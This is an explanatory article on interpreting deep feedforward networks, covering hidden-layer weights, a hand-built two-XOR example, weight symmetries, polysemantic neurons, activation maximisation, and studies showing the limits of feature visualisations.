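# Why the connections between hidden layers are hard to interpret, and how features have been traced through deep feedforward networks

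## What is a hidden layer, and why can one be read from its weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each object that the image might show. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of neurons to the outputs. A training procedure uses examples to adjust how the neurons combine numbers until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody specifies these combinations by hand, a network can do its task well without its builders knowing what steps it uses. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps.

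### From a neuron to a network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is "on" when its activation is above zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studies image networks, describes positive weights as exciting a neuron and negative weights as inhibiting it. The bias sets a threshold. If it is -1, the weighted sum must exceed 1 before the neuron turns on.

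A hidden layer is a layer of neurons between the inputs and the outputs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feedforward network with one or more hidden layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the previous layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) shows a small MLP with 4 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. It has 4 × 5 weights into the hidden layer and 5 × 3 out of it, 35 in all, plus 8 biases.

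Without the ReLU, the hidden layer would add nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It would compute only weighted sums, W1x + b1, where x is the list of inputs, W1 is a matrix (a table of weights with one row per hidden neuron) and b1 is a list of biases. The output layer would multiply this by its own matrix V and add its own biases c, giving (VW1)x + (Vb1 + c). A single layer with matrix VW1 and biases Vb1 + c would compute the same thing. With the ReLU in between, the two layers generally can't be merged this way, so the hidden neurons need an explanation of their own.

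### Reading one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = c + Σ_i v_i ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where y is the list of outputs and the sum runs over the hidden neurons. For neuron number i, w_i is the list of its incoming weights, b_i is its bias and v_i is the list of its outgoing weights. The expression w_i · x is the weighted sum: each input times its weight, all added together.

We can read this layer because each neuron's two lists of weights match the inputs and outputs in length. w_i has one entry for each input, so it can be drawn as an image if the inputs are pixels. v_i has one entry for each output, so if the outputs are scores for the ten digits, it holds one number for each digit. We can then describe the neuron completely without mentioning any other hidden neuron: when w_i · x exceeds -b_i, it adds v_i, multiplied by the excess, to the output.

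scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a worked example from the documentation of a programming library, does this for handwritten digits. Each digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs, and the network has a single hidden layer of 40 neurons. The code takes the 784 incoming weights of a neuron, arranges them in a 28 by 28 square and prints the square in shades of grey. It does so for 16 of the 40 neurons. The network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly after a deliberately short training, and longer training would give smoother pictures. The whole network contains 31,810 weights and biases, and every one of them belongs either to a pixel, to a digit or to a single neuron's threshold.

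In ALVINN, a network from the late 1980s that steered a vehicle, both the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden neuron can be interpreted. The network had 960 inputs from a camera or a laser rangefinder, 5 hidden neurons and 30 outputs for steering directions from left to right. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* displays the weights of one hidden neuron. A road on the left of the image excites it, and its outgoing weights favour a left turn, which brings the vehicle back to the middle of the road. Someone who saw only the incoming weights would know what the neuron detects but not how the network uses it.

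Outgoing weights can also sort a layer's neurons into groups. In a small network with two outputs, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) distinguishes hidden neurons that mainly raise the first output, those that mainly raise the second, and those that lower both. Neurons that raise at least one output have negative biases, with two slight exceptions, and those that lower both have positive biases. So a neuron in the last group is on by default and lowers both outputs until the input switches it off.

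None of this depends on ReLU in particular. Any nonlinear function would do, provided that it acts on each neuron separately.

### Adding a second hidden layer

The formula for one hidden layer can be written more compactly with matrices. The formula for two then stands easily beside it:

One hidden layer: y = c + V ReLU(W1x + b1)

Two hidden layers: y = c + V ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1x + b1) + b2)

The rows of W1 are the lists w_i from before, each still with one entry per input, and each column of V still has one entry per output. The new matrix, W2, has one row for each neuron in the second hidden layer and one column for each neuron in the first. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses this layout for every layer of an MLP.

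The digit classifier in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) has 784 inputs, 64 neurons in the first hidden layer, 16 in the second and 10 outputs. W1 therefore has 64 rows of 784 weights, and we can draw each row as a digit-sized picture. V has 16 columns of 10 weights, with one weight per digit in each column. W2 has 16 rows of 64 weights. The weight in row 5, column 20 is how strongly neuron 20 of the first hidden layer excites or inhibits neuron 5 of the second, and it doesn't correspond to any pixel or digit.

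Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that pictures of first-layer weights are common in work on image networks, because those weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image. They found that researchers rarely look at the weights of later layers.

In principle, one could avoid the problem by using only one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues cite the classical results that one hidden layer with enough neurons can model any function, but the number needed may be impractically large, and deeper networks can often approximate the same function much more compactly. The next example shows this tradeoff on a small scale.

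### The two-XOR network

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The two-XOR network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 for true or -1 for false. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a - b - 1)
- f = ReLU(b - a - 1)
- g = ReLU(c - d - 1)
- h = ReLU(d - c - 1)

The second hidden layer has one neuron, whose activation is the answer, 1 for true and 0 for false:

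- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)

(The letters a to i are names of inputs and neurons here. They are unrelated to the index i and the constants b and c in the formulas above.)

For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), e = ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(-1 - 1 - 1) = 0. The second pair is the same, so g = 1 and h = 0. The four activations add up to 2, so i = ReLU(2 - 1) = 1, which is correct because both XORs are true.

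Changing the second input gives (1, 1, 1, -1). Since a and b are now equal, e and f are both ReLU(0 - 1) = 0, while g is still 1 and h is still 0. The sum is 1, so i = ReLU(1 - 1) = 0, which is again correct because a XOR b is now false.

The remaining inputs follow the same pattern. Neuron e detects when a is true and b is false, and neuron f detects when b is true and a is false, so e + f equals 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise. The sum g + h does the same for c and d.

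| a XOR b | c XOR d | e + f | g + h | i | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The matrix W2 of this network is a single row, (1, 1, 1, 1). From this row and its bias of -1 alone, we can tell that neuron i adds four quantities and turns on when the total exceeds 1. We know that the quantities are halves of two XORs only because we have already read the first hidden layer.

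A network with one hidden layer can compute the same answer. It needs one neuron for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. One such neuron is ReLU(a - b + c - d - 3), which is 1 for (1, -1, 1, -1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Each neuron is readable because it responds to one complete input and raises the output by 1. But the network no longer computes the two XORs as separate steps, and the number of neurons grows quickly. For ten pairs of inputs instead of two, this construction takes 1,024 neurons, while the layout with two hidden layers takes 21.

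Georg Lange and colleagues built the two-XOR network for *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) to test an interpretability method. They set its weights by hand, so its steps are known with certainty, which is rarely true of a trained network.

Their version has residual connections, which are paths that add a layer's input to its output. Each layer therefore adds to a shared list of numbers instead of replacing it. In the two-XOR network this list has nine places, one for each letter from a to i. The first hidden layer reads a to d and writes e to h. The second reads e to h and writes i. The second hidden layer could also have used the original inputs, which remain in the list, but its weights on a, b, c and d are zero. The activations are the same as in the plain version above.

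### Weights, activations and attributions

There are three different things that one can examine in a network, and it is easy to take one for another.

After training, the weights stay the same for every input. Voss and colleagues compare them to the instructions of a compiled program, and the neurons to the registers or variables that hold its intermediate values.

Activations depend on the input. In the two-XOR network, e is 1 for the first input worked through above and 0 for the second, although the weights are the same.

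An attribution is an estimate of how much one neuron contributed to a particular output on a particular input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) calculates it as the neuron's activation times the rate at which the output rises with that activation. In a network with one hidden layer, that rate is the neuron's outgoing weight, so the attributions of all the neurons, together with the output's bias, add up exactly to the output.

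With two hidden layers, the rate can change from input to input. The weight from neuron g to neuron i is always 1, and the activation of g is 1 for both of the inputs worked through above. For (1, -1, 1, -1), neuron i is on, so a small rise in g raises i by the same amount, and the attribution is 1. For (1, 1, 1, -1), the total that reaches the ReLU of neuron i is exactly 0. ReLU has no definite slope at that point, and programmers by convention count it as 0, so the attribution is also 0, even though a small rise in g would turn i on. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* concedes that no attribution method is clearly the right one, and this example illustrates why.

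A more direct check is ablation, which means setting a neuron, feature or weight to zero, or reducing it, and seeing what changes. If we set g to zero for the input (1, -1, 1, -1), the sum falls from 2 to 1 and i falls from 1 to 0, so the answer depended on g. If we set f to zero, nothing changes, because f was already zero. But for the input (-1, 1, 1, -1), the answer does depend on f. With ablation, too, we learn only about the inputs we tried.

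### A limit that holds even for one hidden layer

Understanding a layer takes more than describing each neuron separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, gives an example in which two neurons compute the absolute value of a number x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The first neuron passes on positive numbers, the second passes on negative numbers with the sign reversed, and the absolute value appears only in their sum. Two neurons are easy to add up, but the 40 neurons of the scikit-learn example have 2^40 conceivable on/off combinations, about 1.1 trillion.

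Most of these combinations may never occur, but a picture of one neuron's weights does not show which ones do. In the first hidden layer of the two-XOR network, e and f can never be on together, because a - b and b - a cannot both exceed 1. Seeing this requires comparing the two neurons' weights. Neurons g and h can never be on together either, so only 9 of the 16 conceivable combinations are possible. How often each of the nine occurs depends on the data. If c and d were equal in every example the network received, g and h would never turn on, but their weights would look the same as they do now.

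*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) looks beyond single neurons partly because they do not work in isolation. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. It may belong to a combination of neurons, and one neuron may take part in several such combinations. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

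## What is lost when a second hidden layer is added?

Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, trained MLPs to remove noise from photographs and tried to find out how the networks did it. They compared networks with one, two and four hidden layers on the same task, so their study shows how interpretability changes with depth.

Each network takes a noisy patch of 17 by 17 grey pixels (289 inputs) and returns a cleaned patch of the same size. The same researchers describe the training in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 1* (2012). They added artificial noise to patches from about 1.8 million photographs and adjusted the weights until the outputs came close to the clean originals. Their best networks outperformed the leading denoising methods of the time.

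The neurons in these networks use tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from -1 to 1. It hardly changes numbers near zero, but it flattens out for large ones, so tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999. A neuron on the flat part of the curve is called saturated.

### Denoising with one hidden layer

The simplest network had 2,047 hidden neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights form a 17 by 17 picture, and so do its outgoing weights. Burger and colleagues found that the two pictures were nearly identical apart from their overall strength, although nothing in training forced them to match.

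Most of the pictures showed either a Gabor filter, which is a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges, or a small dot. Others looked like pure noise, partly because the display stretched every picture to full contrast. The weights in these noisy-looking pictures varied very little, and the researchers interpreted the neurons as detectors of the patch's average brightness.

To see what happened to the noise, they fed the network a patch that contained only noise. The output was less noisy than the input. When they removed the tanh and passed the weighted sums through unchanged, the output was noisier than the input, so the saturation of tanh was at least partly responsible for the denoising. For example, if a strong stripe in the image gives a neuron a weighted sum of 4, and noise reduces the sum to 3, the activation falls only from 0.999 to 0.995.

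Another test helps explain why the image survives. The researchers set every weighted sum between -1 and 1 to zero before the tanh, and the network still removed noise. So the strongly active neurons carried most of the image, and these are the neurons that saturation protects. Each neuron detects a small pattern and adds a copy of it to the output. Saturation keeps the strength of the copy steady when noise disturbs the input.

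### Denoising with two and four hidden layers

The next network had two hidden layers of 2,047 neurons each. It removed noise better, but the incoming weights of its first hidden layer were harder to interpret, and many looked noisy when drawn as pictures. A network with four hidden layers of the same size removed noise better again, but the pictures of these weights looked even noisier. The outgoing weights of the last hidden layer still showed stripes and dots.

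The weights between hidden layers do not form pictures. They make up 78% of the weights in the network with two hidden layers (4,190,209 of 5,373,375) and 91% in the network with four.

Burger and colleagues tried two ways around this. In the first, they set one neuron in the first hidden layer to 1 and the rest of that layer to 0, then computed the output patch. It resembled the neuron's incoming weights, more clearly with two hidden layers than with four. In the second, they used activation maximisation, a search for an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For neurons in the last hidden layer, the inputs they found strongly resembled the neurons' outgoing weights. In the third of four hidden layers, where neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights form a picture, the input that best activated a neuron resembled the output the neuron produced when activated alone.

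They concluded that the deeper networks seem to work in the same way as the shallow one, by detecting a feature and adding it to the output. One reason for caution is that the researchers call their single-neuron test tentative, because a real patch activates many neurons together and their effects do not simply add up. Another is that denoising makes this kind of interpretation easier. A denoised patch looks much like the noisy one, so a neuron anywhere in the network can plausibly match a pattern in both. A digit classifier has no such correspondence between its input pixels and its ten output scores.

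The results were less clear for their largest network, which took in patches of 39 by 39 pixels and had hidden layers of 3,072, 3,072, 2,559 and 2,047 neurons. Many of the inputs found by activation maximisation looked like random pixels, especially those for neurons in the third hidden layer.

Another experiment on this network shows how little the readable weights explain. By adding up the pictures in the last layer in suitable amounts, the researchers could reproduce all 11 of their test images almost perfectly, but they could do the same with an image of pure noise, so the pictures alone do not separate image from noise. They then kept the pictures but let a standard algorithm choose the amounts, using as few pictures as possible for each patch. The result was worse than the network's own on every test image, by 0.8 to 2.4 decibels. The researchers inferred that the first three hidden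 layers choose good amounts for the last one, which is the part of the computation that the pictures do not explain.

### Weights that connect neurons to neurons

With two hidden layers, no neuron has weights for both the inputs and the outputs. A neuron in the first hidden layer still has weights for the inputs, and a neuron in the second still has weights for the outputs. With four hidden layers, the neurons in the second and third have weights for neither.

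The review chapter *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes the same loss in an image network, where the input channels of the first layer stand for colours but the meaning of the channels is lost in the hidden layers.

The network still contains all the information. In the two-XOR network, we can replace e, f, g and h with their definitions:

i = ReLU(ReLU(a - b - 1) + ReLU(b - a - 1) + ReLU(c - d - 1) + ReLU(d - c - 1) - 1)

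This formula is exact and is written only in terms of the inputs. It is also short enough to simplify by hand, since the first two terms add up to a XOR b and the next two to c XOR d. The same substitution for one second-layer neuron in the denoising network gives a formula with 2,047 tanh terms, each with 289 pixel weights, for a total of 591,583 weights. A shorter description requires finding what groups of first-layer neurons have in common, which can't be determined from the second layer's weights alone.

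### Different weights, same behaviour

The size of a weight between two hidden layers is partly arbitrary. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe two changes that never affect what a ReLU network computes. One is to multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The other is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases.

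Suppose we multiply everything that enters neuron e of the two-XOR network by 10:

- before: e = ReLU(a - b - 1), with a weight of 1 to neuron i
- after: e = ReLU(10a - 10b - 10), with a weight of 0.1 to neuron i

When a is true and b is false, e is now 10 instead of 1. Neuron i receives 0.1 × 10 = 1, as before. The network still gives the same answer for every input, but its second-layer weights have changed from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.1, 1, 1, 1). Someone who saw only the new weights might think that e hardly matters. If they removed e, the network would give the wrong answer for the two inputs where a is true, b is false and c XOR d is true.

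Rescaling is also possible with one hidden layer, but it interferes less with interpretation there. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule, which assigns a positive factor λ to every neuron, with λ = 1 for the inputs and outputs. Multiplying each neuron's bias by its λ, and each weight from neuron u to neuron v by λ_v / λ_u, leaves the function unchanged.

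For a weight from a pixel, λ_u is 1, so all the incoming weights of a first-layer neuron change by the same factor. The picture these weights form gets stronger or weaker, but its pattern stays the same. For a weight between two hidden layers, both factors are free, so each weight in a row can change by a different amount and the pattern can change. Only the signs and the zeros are certain to stay the same.

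Hidden neurons have no natural order, unlike pixels, which have fixed positions in an image. We could arrange the 64 incoming weights of a second-layer neuron in an 8 by 8 square, but the square would not depict anything, and its pattern would change if we numbered the first-layer neurons differently.

A convention can remove most of this ambiguity. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats normalisation of the parameters as a preliminary step. One possible convention rescales every hidden neuron so that its highest activation on the data is 1. In the altered two-XOR network, this returns e from 10 to 1 and its outgoing weight from 0.1 to 1.

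The ambiguity is also limited. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently regular rules for changing the weights that apply to every possible setting of the weights and always preserve the function. Rescaling makes one number redundant for each hidden neuron, or 80 of the 51,450 weights and biases in the digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons.

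The weights of a tanh network can be changed in even fewer ways without changing its function. Deng and colleagues cite classical results that the function determines the weights, except for the order of the neurons and flips of sign. The denoising networks used tanh and their middle layers were still hard to interpret, so rescaling cannot be the main obstacle.

Some networks can have further freedom, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. One arises when two neurons in neighbouring layers are never on at the same time. When the earlier neuron is off, it outputs zero whatever the weight between them, and when it is on, the later neuron is off and outputs zero. The weight can generally change a little without affecting the output, so its exact value is uninformative. In experiments on networks with random weights, the chance of having no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as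 depth increased, and rose towards one as the number of inputs and the width of the layers increased together.

The range of inputs matters too. The two-XOR network's inputs are always +1 or -1, and on all sixteen combinations, second-layer weights of (1, 1, 5, 5) with a bias of -5 give the same answers as (1, 1, 1, 1) with a bias of -1. If both XORs are true, the total with the new weights is 1 + 5 - 5 = 1. If only one is true, the total is 0 or -4, and the ReLU returns 0. Both conditions are still equally necessary, although the new weights make c XOR d look five times as important as a XOR b. The two versions would differ only on inputs that the network never receives.

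Without a nonlinear function, the ambiguity would be much greater. Two linear layers compute W2W1x, and for any invertible matrix M we can replace W1 with MW1 and W2 with W2M⁻¹ without changing the output, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. The neurons in between could then be almost any mixture of the original ones, and we would have no more reason to call one mixture the true units of the network than any other.

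In a linear network, we could replace neurons e and f with one neuron that holds their sum and another that holds their difference. ReLU prevents this. Before the ReLU, the totals of e and f are a - b - 1 and b - a - 1, so their sum is always -2. The ReLU turns that into 0, so the sum neuron would always be off. By preventing such replacements, the nonlinear function gives individual neurons a definite identity, which helps interpretation but also has a drawback.

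### Inputs whose effect depends on other inputs

The following table shows what happens to neuron i in the two-XOR network when a changes from false to true.

| b | c XOR d | i when a is false | i when a is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | 0 | 1 |
| true | true | 1 | 0 |
| either | false | 0 | 0 |

So a can raise i, lower it or leave it alone. No single weight from a to i could describe all three cases.

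This cannot happen to a neuron in the first hidden layer. Neuron e has a positive weight from a, so raising a can increase e's activation but never lower it. Because e has a threshold, whether raising a has any effect depends on b, but the direction of the effect is fixed. For neurons in the second hidden layer, the direction can change too. We can therefore draw a single picture of how e responds to the inputs, with one weight per input, but we cannot do this for i.

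The geometry shows how much longer the description becomes. Let the inputs take any value, write u for a - b and v for c - d, and plot u and v on the two axes of a graph. Neuron e turns on where u exceeds 1, so its boundary is a single straight line. Neuron i turns on where e + f + g + h exceeds 1, and its boundary depends on which first-layer neurons are on:

- If only e is on, the total is u - 1, and the boundary is at u = 2.
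- If e and g are on, the total is (u - 1) + (v - 1), and the boundary is at u + v = 3.

The other combinations work the same way. Of the nine possible combinations, the one with all four neurons off gives no boundary, and each of the other eight gives one straight piece. These eight pieces form an octagon, with neuron i off inside it and on outside. Grigsby and colleagues call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. It can bend wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off, so its number of pieces can grow rapidly with the width of the first layer.

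*Bilinear Decomposition*, which describes an alternative kind of layer, makes the general point that with ReLU, no simple formula describes how features interact independently of the inputs. For any one activation pattern (which neurons are on and which are off), the network reduces to ordinary weighted sums. But the pattern can change with the input, so a complete description has to cover every pattern that occurs.

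### Neurons without a single meaning

In many trained networks, not every first-layer neuron has a single meaning, because some neurons are polysemantic, like the one that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which we can't consider individually.

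In a network with one hidden layer, a polysemantic neuron's input and output weights fully describe it, however odd the combination looks, so there is no need to name it. A second hidden layer makes names necessary, because its weights specify only which first-layer neurons to add up.

A made-up example shows how the names given to neurons can mislead. Suppose neuron p responds to cats and to cars, while neuron r responds only to cars. Neuron q, in the next layer, has a weight of 1 from p and a weight of -1 from r. If an image contains a cat, p is 1, r is 0, and q receives 1. If it contains a car, both p and r are 1, and q receives 0. So q detects cats. Someone who read the weights separately would conclude from the first that cars excite q and from the second that cars inhibit it, but the two effects cancel.

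Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, seems to mix features even where it had a clean one to begin with. One of its neurons detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers think this spreading, called superposition, saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

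A direction in a layer is a particular combination of its neurons. A layer of n neurons can fit only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but if the directions need only be almost perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Their explanation is that a network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread labelled very preliminary, if two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. Finding the right features in each layer would then not be enough to make the connections clear.

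### The number of weights and paths

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, there would be many paths to interpret. In the denoising network with one hidden layer, an input pixel can influence an output pixel through 2,047 paths, one for each hidden neuron. With two hidden layers there are about 4.2 million paths, and with four there are about 17.6 trillion. The number of weights grows far more slowly, from about 1.2 million with one hidden layer to 5.4 million with two and 13.8 million with four, because many paths share the same weights.

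Researchers usually cope by looking only at the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* does this too, but warns that many small weights remain and that nobody knows how much of the explanation lies in them. In ReLU networks, rescaling can also make an important weight small, as it did with neuron e.

Another option is to compress the weights into a few components, each a weighted group of neurons. A handful of components can sometimes account for the weights of a family of neurons. But a component may be polysemantic, and the nonlinear function acts on individual neurons rather than on components.

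Replacing neurons with units that are easier to interpret can further increase the number of connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) rewrote a small language model in terms of features and pieces of text. The original model had 2.9 million parameters, while the rewritten version had about 331 million weights, one for each pair of connected units. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so the largest weights were not reliably the ones that mattered.

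### Difficulties of principle and of labour

*Visualizing Weights* names three barriers to reading the weights of hidden layers. Contextualisation is the problem of finding out what the neurons at either end of a weight represent. Indirect interactions are meaningful connections that link neurons in non-neighbouring layers or that are not contained in a single matrix. Dimensionality and scale refers to the large number of weights. The five causes described above fit these barriers roughly as follows.

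| Cause | Barrier | Type of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights connect neurons to other neurons | Contextualisation | Labour, if the earlier neurons have clear meanings |
| Neurons can be reordered and rescaled | Contextualisation | Principle, but a convention removes most of it |
| An input's effect depends on other inputs | Indirect interactions | Principle |
| Neurons have several meanings | Contextualisation | Depends on the trained network |
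| There are many weights and paths | Dimensionality and scale | Labour |

No list of four input weights can correctly describe neuron i, however long someone studies the weights, because the effect of a changes direction. A correct description has to take another form, such as the phrase "both XORs are true". *Visualizing Weights* often uses expanded weights, which are computed by multiplying successive matrices and leaving out the nonlinear functions between them, but it acknowledges that these can mislead when the nonlinear functions matter.

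Polysemantic neurons are harder to classify. The two-XOR network has none, so adding a second hidden layer does not always produce them. Studying a polysemantic neuron for longer will not reveal a single meaning, so it may be better to describe the layer in units other than neurons.

To put weights in context, *Visualizing Weights* proposes labelling each neuron with an image that strongly activates it. The neuroimaging chapter objects that such images can themselves be hard to interpret, in which case the method only moves the problem from the weights to the features.

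## Can a deep neuron be described by the inputs that activate it?

The weights into a second-layer neuron connect it only to other neurons, but its activation depends on the network's inputs, which have known meanings. So we could leave out the first hidden layer and describe the neuron directly in terms of pixels, or of a, b, c and d. Researchers have tried this by looking for the inputs that activate a neuron most, by multiplying the weight matrices together, by writing out an exact formula for each activation pattern, and by dividing a single activation among the inputs. Neuron i of the two-XOR network is a useful test for these methods because we know the correct description, which is that a differs from b and c differs from d.

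### Searching for the best input

The simplest method is to run the network on a dataset and look at the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that it is unclear how many examples to keep and how to combine them. Often only part of an example matters, and it is hard to see which part.

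They proposed activation maximisation instead, the search that Burger and colleagues later applied to their denoising networks. It looks for

x* = the input x of length ρ for which h(x) is highest

where h(x) is the neuron's total before the nonlinear function. The length of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and ρ is the average length of the real examples. Without this limit, the search could often raise the total forever by making the input larger. The search begins with random noise. It calculates how the total would change with each input value, moves all the values a little in the direction that raises the total, rescales the result to length ρ, and repeats until the total stops rising.

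For a first-layer neuron, activation maximisation produces a picture of the neuron's incoming weights, because a weighted sum is highest when the input is proportional to the weights. The method therefore extends this kind of picture to deeper layers.

Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that most activates a neuron in networks with three hidden layers, some trained on handwritten digits and others on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron, and to their surprise most runs led to roughly the same picture. Some third-layer neurons in the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, and some deeper neurons in the photograph networks produced corners. Each picture mainly activated the neuron it was made for. But when they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single best picture.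 They suspected the method had worked before only because the images were simple.

Neuron i has more than one best input even though it has only four inputs in all. Its activation is 1 for (1, -1, 1, -1), (1, -1, -1, 1), (-1, 1, 1, -1) and (-1, 1, -1, 1), and 0 for the other twelve combinations. Erhan and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with several maxima:

- Average them. For neuron i, the average is (0, 0, 0, 0), which does not activate the neuron.
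- Keep the one with the highest activation. Here all four are equal, and any one of them would make i look like a detector of one particular combination.
- Show them all. This works for neuron i, but someone still has to notice that a always differs from b and c from d.

The search can also end at an input that is not one of the real ones. All the real inputs of the two-XOR network have length 2. Among all inputs of this length, the total entering neuron i has eight separate peaks. Four are the correct inputs, where the total is 1. The other four are inputs such as (1.41, -1.41, 0, 0), where the total is 0.83. In this example, neuron e is active enough to exceed the threshold by itself, even though c and d are equal. A search that starts nearby will stop there, since every small change lowers the total. If a - b and c - d both start between -1 and 1, the search cannot begin, because every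 first-layer neuron is off and small changes have no effect.

If we drop the limit on length, real inputs no longer produce the highest activations. The input (2, -2, 1, 1) gives e = 3 and i = 2, twice the activation of any real input, although c XOR d is false.

If we instead keep each input between -1 and 1, the four correct inputs are again the best ones, but most searches fail to reach them. A search succeeds only if a and b start more than 1 apart, and c and d do too. Each pair has a one in four chance of this at a random starting point, so only one start in sixteen succeeds. The others stop with neuron i off. Erhan and colleagues also tried keeping pixel values within their real range, but this gave worse pictures of digits, so they let the values go outside it.

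Later researchers changed the search to favour more natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such preferences, called regularisers, because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that hand-designed regularisers may introduce outside biases. A picture may then be recognisable because of the regulariser rather than the neuron.

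For neurons with several best inputs, Cadena, Weis and colleagues searched for a batch of images at once in *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018). Each image had to activate the neuron strongly and differ as much as possible from the others. In principle, a batch of four could recover all the best inputs of neuron i.

A stronger activation does not guarantee a clearer picture either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the search to a model of brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the repetition with the highest activation did not give the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye from several repetitions. This makes sense for a region already known to respond to faces. But if a neuron's role is unknown, researchers could choose the picture that fits their expectations.

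### How much does the best input explain?

The pictures that activation maximisation produces are usually called feature visualisations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether they help people predict what a neuron in an image network will do. Participants saw two copies of an image, each with a square covering a different part, and had to decide which square changed the neuron's activation more. Guessing would be right half the time.

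| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No visualisation | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Alternatives, such as strongly activating photographs | 66–67% |

The margins of error were 3 to 4 percentage points, so feature visualisations helped, but not noticeably more than ordinary photographs.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network processes a feature visualisation the same way it processes a photograph. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron corresponds to a known class of objects. If a visualisation for the class "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats.

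They compared the activations layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a cat visualisation resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity increased only in the last third.

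This result is especially relevant to hidden layers because a visualisation can activate the right neuron at the end while activating the wrong ones in earlier layers, which makes it poor evidence of the steps in between. The experiment covers one network and one kind of visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

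They also built networks with deliberately misleading visualisations. In one, they added a small classifier that could tell photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier's output switched a neuron's input between two other neurons, so the neuron could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy. Visualisations alone are therefore not a reliable way to inspect a network that someone else built.

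The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues also applies to networks that weren't designed to mislead. They prove that even if we know exactly where a function is highest and lowest, we generally can't predict its value anywhere else. This holds for neural networks in general and for several simpler families of functions. Among the families they consider, such predictions are fully guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

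Suppose we change the bias of neuron i in the two-XOR network from -1 to 0, so that it computes ReLU(e + f + g + h). Its four best inputs stay the same, although its activation for them is now 2. But it now also activates, at half strength, when only one XOR is true, so it responds to twelve of the sixteen inputs instead of four. We couldn't tell this neuron from the original, which requires both XORs to be true, by looking only at the best inputs.

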